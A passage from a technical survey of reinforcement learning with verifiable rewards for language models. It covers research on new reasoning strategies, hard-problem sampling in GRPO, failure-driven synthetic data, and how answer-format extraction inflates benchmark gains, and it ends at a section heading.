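A solution can be very rare even when each of its steps is fairly common. If a base model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.25, the whole solution has a probability of about one in a million, too low for the model to be likely to find it in any practical number of samples. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the probability of the whole solution rises to 35%. Training on shorter problems that share those steps could do this before the model had ever sampled the ten-step solution.

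Lifan Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to compose functions it had already learned. However, the model's pretraining set was large and unknown, and may have included similar compositions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this uncertainty by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented language.

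The language has 20 letters and rules for expanding letters into strings, such as b into dff. A contraction reverses a rule, turning dff back into b. Pretraining used long chains of random single expansions and contractions. In the reinforcement-learning task, the model had to contract a string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final letter and the form of the text, but not on whether each step followed the rules.

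The model could solve the easiest problems, at level 1, within the step limit by contracting one rule at a time. At level 2 that approach took one step too many, and each higher level added another. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test added levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 63%, 19%, 6%, 0% and 0% of the problems at the five levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

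The researchers could see how the model's steps changed during training because they could check each one against the rules. Early on, the model mostly used single contractions. It then began to merge them. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can replace bae with a in one step. By about iteration 12,500, merged steps outnumbered single contractions, and the model increasingly reused merged steps it had found earlier.

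Rejection fine-tuning, which applies SFT to the model's own successful responses, improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one correct response and five incorrect ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole correct response, including the shortcut. GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of 1.73 once and −0.58 five times, a total of about −1.2, so it discourages the shortcut.

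Merged steps emerged readily only when the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive contractions as well as the individual rules. They did not emerge readily with a control dataset that had about the same overall share of contractions but fewer consecutive ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, this time on simplifying logic circuits. After SFT on removing one gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four longer levels, with 16 attempts each. It also learned a simplification that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

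These results are consistent with the tilting formula, since a merged step is a sequence of tokens that already had a small positive probability before training. But they contradict the stronger claim that RLVR only increases the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce with a realistic number of samples. However, the problems were chosen so that shortcuts would help, and the experiments don't show how often shortcuts would help in ordinary mathematics or programming.

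### When a final reward identifies the right steps

A reward for the final answer doesn't identify which steps were responsible. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when such a reward is still enough for a model to learn to combine steps correctly. In their simplified model, a solution has $S$ steps, and at each step the policy chooses from a fixed list of operations it can already perform. Training reinforces only the responses whose final answer passes a check.

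The result depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio. For an operation $j$ at step $s$, it is

$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid j \text{ chosen at step } s)}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid j \text{ not chosen at step } s)}$$

If the ratio is above 1, the operation is more common in correct responses than in responses generally, so training on the correct ones makes the operation more likely. If the ratio is below 1, training makes the operation less likely.

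If the right operation at every step has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and every wrong one has a ratio below 1, the number of updates needed for a solution of $S$ steps grows roughly like $(1+1/\alpha)\,S^2$, so a solution twice as long takes about four times as many. The ratios can meet this condition when a wrong step lowers the chance of a correct answer without eliminating it. If each wrong step independently halves that chance, $\alpha$ is at least 1 however long the solution is.

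Some problems, such as parity, give no such partial credit. The model must work out which of $d$ bits to multiply together, where each bit is 1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so choosing one bit correctly helps only if all the other choices are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in 524,000 for 20 bits.

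A poor base model can also steer training towards the wrong solution. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each of them 1 or 2. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt but "2, 2" only after prompt 1. Let $p$ be the probability of writing a 1 at each step. If the first digit is a 1, the answer is correct with probability $p$. If it is a 2, the answer is correct with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for writing a 1 is therefore

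$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which is above 1 only if $p$ is above one third. Barzilai and colleagues proved that, with very large batches, a model that starts above this value ends up with 100% accuracy, while one that starts below it ends up at 50%. Both could represent the perfect solution, and neither had a probability of zero for it.

### Facts, skills and combinations

Whether RLVR can extend a model therefore depends on what the model lacks. Most of the evidence for new abilities comes from cases where the model can already carry out each step but rarely combines them.

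Reasoning usually can't recover a missing fact, such as an arbitrary name or date. A reward can confirm a lucky guess, but that doesn't help the model with the next fact. On 433 short factual questions in Wu and colleagues' tests, the first version of ProRL gained 3 correct answers and lost 26. A model that lacks a fact needs text that contains it or a tool to look it up.

A missing skill is an operation that the model can't carry out reliably, even as a single step. Abdulsalam and colleagues had to use SFT to teach Qwen what their invented symbols for logic gates meant before reinforcement learning could teach it to combine gates. In Barzilai and colleagues' theory, the model has the operations from the start, and choosing the right one too rarely lengthens training. When the initial probability of the right operation is the limiting factor, their bound on training time grows with the inverse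 square of that probability, so lowering it from 10% to 1% makes the bound at least a hundred times as large. A stronger teacher can supply the missing operation directly, which may be why distillation extended coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

A combination of skills can become a single skill during training. Contracting "bae" to "a" was at first a combination of two rules, but once the model did it in one step, it could use that step in longer combinations.

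### Chains of thought outside the training distribution

After supervised training on worked examples, a model can fail to combine two steps it knows if the examples never combined them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training language models with 62,000 to three billion parameters from scratch. A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before its answer.

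The tasks used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each example applied two operations in a row and showed the intermediate string. Because the researchers generated all the data, they knew which combinations the models had seen.

Accuracy was 100% on combinations seen in training. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations got the fourth right 0.01% of the time, although it had seen both operations. Accuracy was 0% when the test included an operation absent from training.

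When the models made mistakes, they were following the order of operations they had learned. One model had seen only the alphabet shift followed by the rotation. Asked to shift HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then rotated the letters to get HFCU instead of shifting them back to HUSP. When a model had to apply two familiar operations in the opposite order, it still used the order it knew. This made every intermediate step wrong, but every final answer was right because these two operations give the same result in either order.

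Changes in length had a similar effect. A model trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of three and five letters. Zhao, Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on tasks with two operations. Both scored 100% on tasks with two operations and 0% on tasks with one. On tasks with three, Llama scored 0% and Qwen scored 0.26%. On new pairs of known operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen scored 0.01%.

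A little new data fixed the task failures. Accuracy on a previously unseen combination rose quickly when about 1.5 in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples contained it. This suggests that the models could represent the missing combination but that their earlier training didn't favor it, since three pairs of operations provide little evidence for a general rule about combining them. As in the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, examples alone don't determine the answer for inputs they leave out.

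Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training distribution and breaks down outside it. They support this with a bound in which the target risk exceeds the training risk by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions. But an upper bound allows for failure at a large distance without implying that it will happen. A model that had learned to apply each operation separately would make no errors at any distance.

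The experiments show that fluent intermediate steps don't prove a model has learned the procedure they describe, but they can't show how a model behaves after training on far more varied data. Model size made little difference to the results, but every model in a comparison learned from the same narrow data. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models had broad pretraining, but were then fine-tuned on a task that always had exactly two steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model was also small and trained from scratch, yet it learned new combinations once its pretraining included longer chains and it was rewarded for solving longer problems.

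In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. No training set could have contained those proofs, so the failures of small models on letter puzzles don't show a general limit on reasoning beyond the training data. The proofs don't settle the dispute about RLVR, because they don't separate its effect from the effects of pretraining and search. When a program can check proofs, a search has to find a correct one only once, so a large enough search can use solutions that the model produces too rarely to raise pass@1 much.

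## Hard problems in reasoning training, from 2025

RLVR can reward only responses the model samples, so problems it rarely solves have little influence on training, even if they make up much of the data.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO judges each response against the others in its group. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, every advantage is zero, and the rewards provide no training signal. The same happens if all eight are right. If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both right and wrong answers is

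$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate $p$ | All wrong | All right | Mixed | Groups needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 12.9 |

In supervised fine-tuning, an improbable demonstration produces a large gradient. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured smaller gradients on harder problems, and it argues that easy problems dominate the updates. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 64,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt at each step, and many prompts went for long stretches of training without a correct response.

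*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and performance across training checkpoints. This is weak evidence that all-wrong groups hold training back, because a worse model fails more problems whatever made it worse.

Later in training, the training weight shifts towards problems that the model has nearly mastered. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through MATH. The share of training weight on problems that the model solved about seven or eight times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The model kept getting more reliable on the training problems after its accuracy on new ones had levelled off.

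### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and university collaborators, introduced a filter called dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts and sampling responses until the batch is full of groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. The filter was mainly meant to address the growing number of prompts that the model always solved, which left fewer useful groups in each batch and made the updates noisier.

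A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Four changes to the training raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. The experiment added the changes one at a time, in a single order, so dynamic sampling might have added more or less than eight points if it had come earlier.

Dynamic sampling fills the batch but does not restore the balance between easy and hard problems. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half a rate of 1%. With eight responses per prompt, the hard prompts make up only 7% of the groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. Filtering does not change this share, because it only replaces groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and gives harder prompts more samples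 instead. This takes many responses. At a success rate of 1%, an even chance of at least one success requires 69 responses, and a 95% chance requires 299.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the success rate $p$ on each problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises $\log p$ instead. Since $\nabla\log p = \nabla p/p$, this weights each problem's gradient by $1/p$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 100 at 1%.

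In practice, as *RL2ML* (2026) explains, the method averages the gradients of the correct responses' log-probabilities and makes no update if there are none. With $N$ responses, the average weight on $\nabla p$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

For eight responses and a success rate of 1%, this is only 7.7 instead of 100.

To see how much this matters, suppose a single raw score determines $p$ through the logistic function. The table gives the average upward push on that score. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole row.

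| Objective | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unlimited responses | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, eight responses | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Log success rate, eight responses | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Log success rate, unlimited responses | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With unlimited responses, the logarithm reproduces the $1-p$ slope of cross-entropy, so the hardest problem gets the strongest push. With eight responses, it helps most at a success rate of 10%. At 1%, the push is less than a sixth of that at 50%, because most groups of eight contain no correct response to weight.

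A group with both correct and incorrect responses can also miss a rare kind of correct solution. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and one in 20 of all responses uses an unusual method that works. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a group is mixed but lacks that method, which here is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The update then favours the correct responses in the group and can make the unusual method less likely.

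Their remedy, adapted from focal loss, multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-\text{share correct})^\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the factor is 0.94 for a group with one correct response in eight and 0.35 for a group with seven. On six mathematics benchmarks, this weighting raised the average pass@1 of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO from 37.3% to 38.6%, and its pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. The base model's pass@256 was 70.5%, so the weighting prevented a loss of coverage but did not extend coverage. Ordinary GRPO with groups of 32 did about as well but needed four times as many samples.

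*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantages of rare correct responses that dynamic sampling finds. Neither method has any effect on a group in which every response is wrong.

Weighting rare successes more heavily is risky because some of them are accidents. Suppose one response in 200 reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. These responses make up 1% of the correct ones on a problem with a 50% success rate, but half of them on a problem with a 1% success rate. A larger weight amplifies the faulty responses along with the sound ones, much as training on high-loss cases amplifies wrong labels.

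*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studied the effect of problem difficulty by training on one problem at a time. Improvements on easy and medium problems tended to carry over to other problems. Improving on hard problems required much larger changes to the policy and sometimes damaged existing abilities, though the damage often appeared only after the effects had accumulated. Problems the model never solved did little harm because they produced little reward-driven learning.

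Hard problems as a group can still be useful for training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, two three-billion-parameter models learned much more slowly when trained only on hard problems, but ended with a higher pass@128 on problems that the base model could not solve.

### Hints, partial solutions and ranked failures

If the model never solves a problem unaided, training can temporarily make the problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the first part of a reference solution and adjusts how much it reveals. The training signal is strongest when about half the responses are correct. Without such help, GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems in 16 attempts.

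Adding hints to training prompts creates another covariate shift, because the prompts the model faces in use won't include them. *POPE* (2026) trains on equal numbers of hard problems with and without guidance from human solutions, and finds that what the model learns with guidance carries over to the unguided versions. It also reports that ordinary training can make a model worse at some hard problems as the model begins to solve easier ones, and attributes this to interference between tasks.

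*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) adds two solved examples to half the prompts at the start of training, then steadily lowers that share to zero. On Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases, the method raised the share of problems solved from 5.0% to 26.3%. It also beat GRPO on five kinds of puzzle with both models tested. But when combined with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, it helped on three of the puzzles and hurt on two, with accuracy on matrix manipulation falling from 8.7% to 1.7%.

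Help with one problem may teach a model little about others. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a teacher's derivations raised the model's success rate from 12% to 59% on the hard problems they covered, but did not raise it on neighbouring problems.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) looks for a training signal in failed responses. Hard problems often stayed unsolved for many training steps, then abruptly became solvable. Before this change, the model's uncertainty was concentrated early in its failed responses. The proposed method ranks wrong responses and gives them different advantages, so a group with no correct responses can still contribute to training. Part of the training signal then depends on a guess about which wrong responses are promising, rather than on the answer checker.

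### Building new data from failures

Xu and colleagues, whose Alibaba report supplied the list of four mechanisms, changed the training data instead of the advantages. They first trained their Logics-STEM models with supervised fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples, selected from 7.2 million. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions. The researchers used solution length as a measure of difficulty and kept every example in the longest quarter, half of those in the next quarter, and a sample of the shorter ones.

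Xu and colleagues compared this mixture with selection by length alone, using 200,000 examples for each. Favouring long solutions raised the score on AIME 2025 from 53.1% to 55.6%, equivalent to less than one of the contest's 30 problems. It lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.9% to 46.9%, and on a broader science test from 79.2% to 75.8%. They also report a significant drop on MATH500, but it is only from 95.5% to 95.35%.

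The second stage looks for what the fine-tuned model still gets wrong:

1. Test the model on a target set, including AIME 2025, MATH500 and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and collect the questions it gets wrong.
2. For each of these questions, retrieve the 30 most similar documents from a collection of papers, textbooks and technical reports.
3. Have DeepSeek-R1 write two new problems with answers from each document.
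4. Have it solve each new problem again from the question alone. If the two answers agree, keep the problem. If not, collect more answers, take the majority answer and keep the problem as a "hard example".
5. Favour problems with long solutions, then continue training on the new problems, usually mixed with old data.

One wrong answer can therefore lead to as many as 60 new problems. The documents supply material that the old data lacked. In terms of distributions, training moves from $P_0$ to

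$$P_1 = \lambda P_0 + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{syn}}$$

where $P_{\text{syn}}$ is the distribution of the synthetic problems and $\lambda$ is the share of old data. The fourth step carries a risk: if DeepSeek-R1's answers disagree, the problem may be hard, but it may also be ambiguous or have a wrong majority answer.

The table shows the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. BeyondAIME and HMMT are sets of competition problems, and the last column is the plain average.

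| Second stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 85.6 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 98.9 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| SFT, 34,000 new | 88.8 | 83.1 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| SFT, 34,000 new and 10,000 old | 90.8 | 84.8 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 97.4 | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| SFT, 34,000 new and 30,000 old | 91.9 | 85.6 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 97.4 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
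| SFT, 150,000 new and 150,000 old | 89.6 | 85.6 | 64.4 | 71.7 | 97.8 | 74.8 | 80.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.4 | 87.1 | 62.5 | 74.8 | 98.4 | 73.9 | 81.2 |

Training on the failure-driven problems alone lowered all six scores. Mixing them with a roughly equal amount of old data produced a small average gain. None of these runs used problems from randomly chosen documents, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from targeting failures rather than from further training on fresh problems.

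To get 150,000 new problems, Xu and colleagues accepted documents less closely related to each failure. Compared with the smaller mixture, the AIME 2025 score was unchanged and the MATH500 score rose slightly, although they describe gains on BeyondAIME and GPQA-Diamond and drops on everything else. The average hardly moved despite more than four times as much data. They suggest that the extra documents were less relevant, which is plausible but untested.

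Data close to a failure may not be the best remedy for it. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning, training on problems based on failed science questions led to 74.8% on HMMT, a mathematics contest, compared with 70.4% for problems based on failed mathematics questions. The science-based data also did better on AIME 2025, by 87.1% to 86.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned from science questions transfers more widely.

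### Testing on the source of the failures

The final results include several of the benchmarks used to find the model's failures. Even if no test question is copied, the choice of documents depends on which test questions the model got wrong. Scores on those benchmarks are therefore not unbiased estimates of target risk.

Reusing benchmarks as sources doesn't seem to have inflated the gain from reinforcement learning much. Six of the ten reported benchmarks match tests that Xu and colleagues name as sources in their main method or in the comparison of science and mathematics data. In the published scores, the reinforcement-learning stage raised the average by 0.9 points on these six and by 1.0 point on the other four. This rough comparison could easily miss a small effect.

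### What the theorem proves

Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their method. Let $\nabla\mathcal{L}^*$ be the gradient of the target risk, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_0$ the gradient on the old data and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_1$ the gradient on the new mixture. The theorem assumes that the two training gradients have equal length and that the target set represents $P^*$ well. It concludes that

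$$\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}^*,\nabla\mathcal{L}_1\rangle \geq \langle\nabla\mathcal{L}^*,\nabla\mathcal{L}_0\rangle$$

so a small step on the new mixture lowers target risk at least as much as a step of the same length on the old data.

The proof divides cases into successes, where it assumes that the average gradient is about zero, and failures, where the average gradient is $v^*$. If failures make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the old data and a share $q$ of the target, then

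$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_0 \approx \varepsilon v^*, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}^* \approx q v^*$$

Under these approximations, the old gradient points in the same direction as the target gradient, so a new gradient of the same length can't have a larger inner product with the target. It can have an equal one only if it also points in that direction. The proof derives its inequality by comparing gradients of different lengths, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that the lengths are equal.

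For example, suppose $v^*$ has length 1 and failures make up 5% of the old data, so the old gradient has length 0.05. Suppose also that the gradient from the synthetic problems has length 1 but points partly in the wrong direction, with a cosine of 0.8 to $v^*$. In an equal mixture of old and new data, the component along $v^*$ is $0.5\times0.05 + 0.5\times0.8 = 0.425$, which is 8.5 times as large as before. But when both gradients are rescaled to length 1, the old gradient's component is 1 and the mixture's is 0.82.

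The remaining benefit is a stronger signal per update. A higher learning rate would have the same effect if gradients were exact, but with small batches it would also amplify the noise. If 5% of the old examples are failures, a batch of 64 contains about three of them, and the other 61 add mostly noise. A batch with more failures has a better signal-to-noise ratio, provided the gradients from the synthetic problems point in roughly the right direction.

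The stronger argument for the method comes from cases where the proof's approximations fail. The proof uses the same $v^*$ for failures in the old data and in the target. If the old data lack the kinds of problem that the model fails in the target, their gradients can point in a different direction, and adding new problems can improve it. The proof also assumes that the gradients of successes average to zero, which is doubtful. Under that assumption, old examples that the model already handled would be useless in the mixture, but removing the old data lowered every score.

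### General data as a regulariser

*Dr. Post-Training* takes a different approach to a small target set. It computes a gradient from a few target examples, which shows the desired direction but is noisy. It then allows the model to move only in directions that the general training data support:

$$u = \arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-\hat g_*\|^2$$

Here $\hat g_*$ is the gradient on the target examples, and $U$ is a set of possible updates built from the current training batch. This is ordinary training if $U$ contains only the batch's average gradient, and training on the target examples alone if $U$ contains every direction. The main method lies between these extremes, updating each layer with the four of eight training examples whose gradients best match the target gradient for that layer. A smaller $U$ gives less noise but more bias towards the general data.

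The table shows scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 16 target examples per task. The first row uses Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and the others use F1.

| Target task | General data | Per-layer selection | Target examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 22.4 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 4.9 | 48.3 | 51.1 |
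| Questions from memory (Natural Questions) | 12.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Questions from memory (SQuAD) | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Sixteen examples were enough to teach the model the desired form of answer when the prompt contained the necessary information. They could not teach it the knowledge it needed to answer from memory, and the general data helped with those tasks. These results are consistent with the distinction between conditional output shift, which a few labelled target examples can often correct, and missing coverage, which requires more data.

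Per-layer selection raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH500 from 63.6% to 65.1% when the target was 32 carefully prepared mathematics examples. The score fell to 62.8% when the target examples came from the training pool's own sources, so the quality of the examples mattered even though there were few of them.

Unlike Logics-STEM, this method creates no new problems, so it can only use directions already present in the general data. It also keeps its test questions separate from the examples that guide training. In RLVR, it sets aside a small batch of training problems every fourth round and uses the reward gradient on that batch as the target. Per-layer selection reached higher final accuracy than standard GRPO, and generating the extra target responses took an eighth as much compute as generating the ordinary training responses. But estimating the target gradient requires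 some correct responses, so a batch of only problems the model never solves would provide no usable gradient.

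## Answer format and what the grader reads, from 2025

Programs computed most of the scores in the last two sections. Before a program can compare an answer with the key, a component called the answer extractor has to find the answer in the model's text. A model can score lower because of format if it keeps answering in the format it was trained on when the user asks for another, or if it states the right answer where the extractor doesn't look.

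The two failures look the same in a table of scores. In the first, the model fails on its target, because software that needs an option letter can't use a number. In the second, the model may have a low risk under $P^*$, but the measurement fails because the extractor computes a different loss from the one people care about.

### Trained on one format, asked for another

While developing Logics-STEM, Xu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on problems with only numeric answers. The model became worse at replying with option letters, so its scores dropped significantly on GPQA-Diamond and two other sets of science questions. They give no figures for this trial, but they think the same effect explains the scores of Klear-Reasoner-8B, another team's reasoning model, which they tested before and after its reinforcement learning.

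| Benchmark | Answers | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Numbers | 32.1% | 48.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Option letters | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| R-Bench | Option letters | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and technology | Option letters | 79.9% | 59.8% |
| CMMLU, science and technology | Option letters | 81.8% | 63.9% |

The model improved on competition mathematics and got worse on every multiple-choice test. Responses that ran out of tokens don't explain the drop, because the GPQA-Diamond score still fell from 63.6% to 43.6% with twice the token limit. The share of GPQA-Diamond questions that the model got right at least once in 16 attempts also fell, from 90.9% to 77.8%. That could happen if the model often wrote no letter or if it kept choosing the same wrong one. Checking whether the responses contained the right option in another form would show how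 much of the drop was due to format.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested the effect directly in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. Some copies earned the reward only for correct answers in a box, and others only for correct answers after four hash signs. The researchers then asked every copy to answer in each format and counted how often it complied, whether or not the answer was right.

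Before training, the model put an answer after hash signs in 95.5% of responses when asked to. After training with boxes, it did so in 60.1%, 25.6%, 98.0%, 59.5% and 21.1% of responses in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In the four runs that got worse, almost every response without the hash signs had a box instead. The same four got worse under two rewordings of the request. In contrast, the copies trained with hash signs still used a box in at least 99.5% of responses when asked for one, perhaps because Qwen models tend to box mathematics answers anyway.

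A mismatch in answer format is a conditional output shift if the input is the problem alone, because the correct output for the same problem is "5" in training and "B" in the target. If the input also includes the instruction, the mismatch is one of support, because a target prompt may ask for hash signs when every training prompt asks for a box. During such training, a policy that follows the instruction and a policy that always writes a box earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor following the instruction.

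Varying the requested format during training would break this tie. The final Logics-STEM run came closer to doing so, because its reward program checked option letters on multiple-choice questions as well as answers to mathematics problems. The model's GPQA-Diamond score rose slightly instead of falling. The training problems also differed from those in the failed trial, so the comparison is not controlled.

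### Correct answers that the extractor misses

If only boxed answers are graded, a model's score rises when it starts to box correct answers that it previously gave in a sentence. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning comes from this. The study covers seven pairs of publicly released models, each a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics.

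On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ends with a boxed B. Both are right, but an extractor that detects only boxed answers gives credit only to the trained model.

Lyu generated each model's responses once and scored them twice. The first scoring used extractors copied from public evaluation and training code. The second used one fixed extractor that accepts a boxed letter, a letter alone on a line, or a letter after a set phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds no answer, it counts the response as wrong for either model.

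Let $g_{\text{rep}}$ be the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's according to the public extractor, and $g_{\text{fix}}$ the same difference according to the fixed one. Then

$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

Suppose the base model answers 70% of questions correctly and boxes 30% of its answers, while the trained model answers 74% correctly and boxes 80%. Each model boxes right and wrong answers at the same rate. If the extractor reads only boxed answers, the models score $0.7\times0.3 = 21\%$ and $0.74\times0.8 = 59\%$, a gain of 38 points. With an extractor that finds every answer, the gain is 4 points. Formatting therefore accounts for 34 of the 38 points, or about 90%.

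The main result concerns three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the subject of most of the training: MMLU, its harder variant MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Only four pairs, all with seven billion parameters, showed a clear gain that the fixed extractor could read. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. Lyu adds up the gains before dividing, so that a comparison with a tiny gain can't dominate, and gets a pooled format share of 82%.

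The trained models put their answers in boxes more often than the base models did. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 58.3% of the trained models' responses contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. On free-form mathematics problems, both the base and trained models used a box 96% to 97% of the time, and there was almost no format gain with extractors that accept only boxed answers.

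The pooled figure includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. This rule raises the share, because a large format gain helps a comparison to qualify. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%. The share was 86% with prompts that didn't specify a format and still 79% with prompts that included an instruction to box the answer, because the base models often didn't follow it.

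### How far the 82% reaches

The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of extractor. The table shows the gains measured with five extractors on the same responses that Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor gave to 500 ARC-Challenge questions.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then answers stated in set phrases | +9.8 |
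| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even the fixed extractor overstated the gain here. It missed 43 correct answers from the base model, mostly because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Using the Qwen2.5-Math extractor as the reference would raise the format share for these responses from 68% to 97%.

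To check the fixed extractor more generally, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 responses and report the option each one settled on. A third model resolved disagreements. The models were given the question, the options and the response, but not the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the response. When the fixed extractor found an answer, they identified the same one 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer where the extractor had found none, and these answers were more often correct for the trained models. When the responses are scored using the models' readings, the format share is 77%.

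The difference between the two methods was inconclusive by the criterion Lyu had set in advance. The sample is too small to tell whether 77% and 82% really differ, though both are far above half. All three readers were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and no person has checked the responses.

The result also rests on a narrow set of models. The three pairs built on Qwen models contribute 98.5% of the total reported gain, and two of those share a base model. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When prompted to box its answer, that base model did so in 99.2% of its responses, compared with 42.2% for the base models of the four main pairs. Under a rule Lyu set beforehand, the 32B result limits the 82% figure to models with seven billion parameters or fewer. But the 32B pair also came from a different laboratory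 with a different training recipe, so size may not explain the lower format share.

A small trial with a Llama model had the opposite result. Accuracy measured with the fixed extractor fell by 19 points after training, mainly because the trained model stopped writing answers where the extractor searched for them. Among the answers the extractor could read, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after.

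None of these figures separates the effect of answer format from the rest of a developer's published gain. Lyu used new prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' authors don't use them for. The developers of six of the seven trained models in the main study reported that one of the six rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, but Lyu did not reproduce their evaluation. Still, at least 13 of the 17 published results on such tests that Lyu traced relied on extracting answers from text, so format could have affected them.

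### Rewarding the format alone

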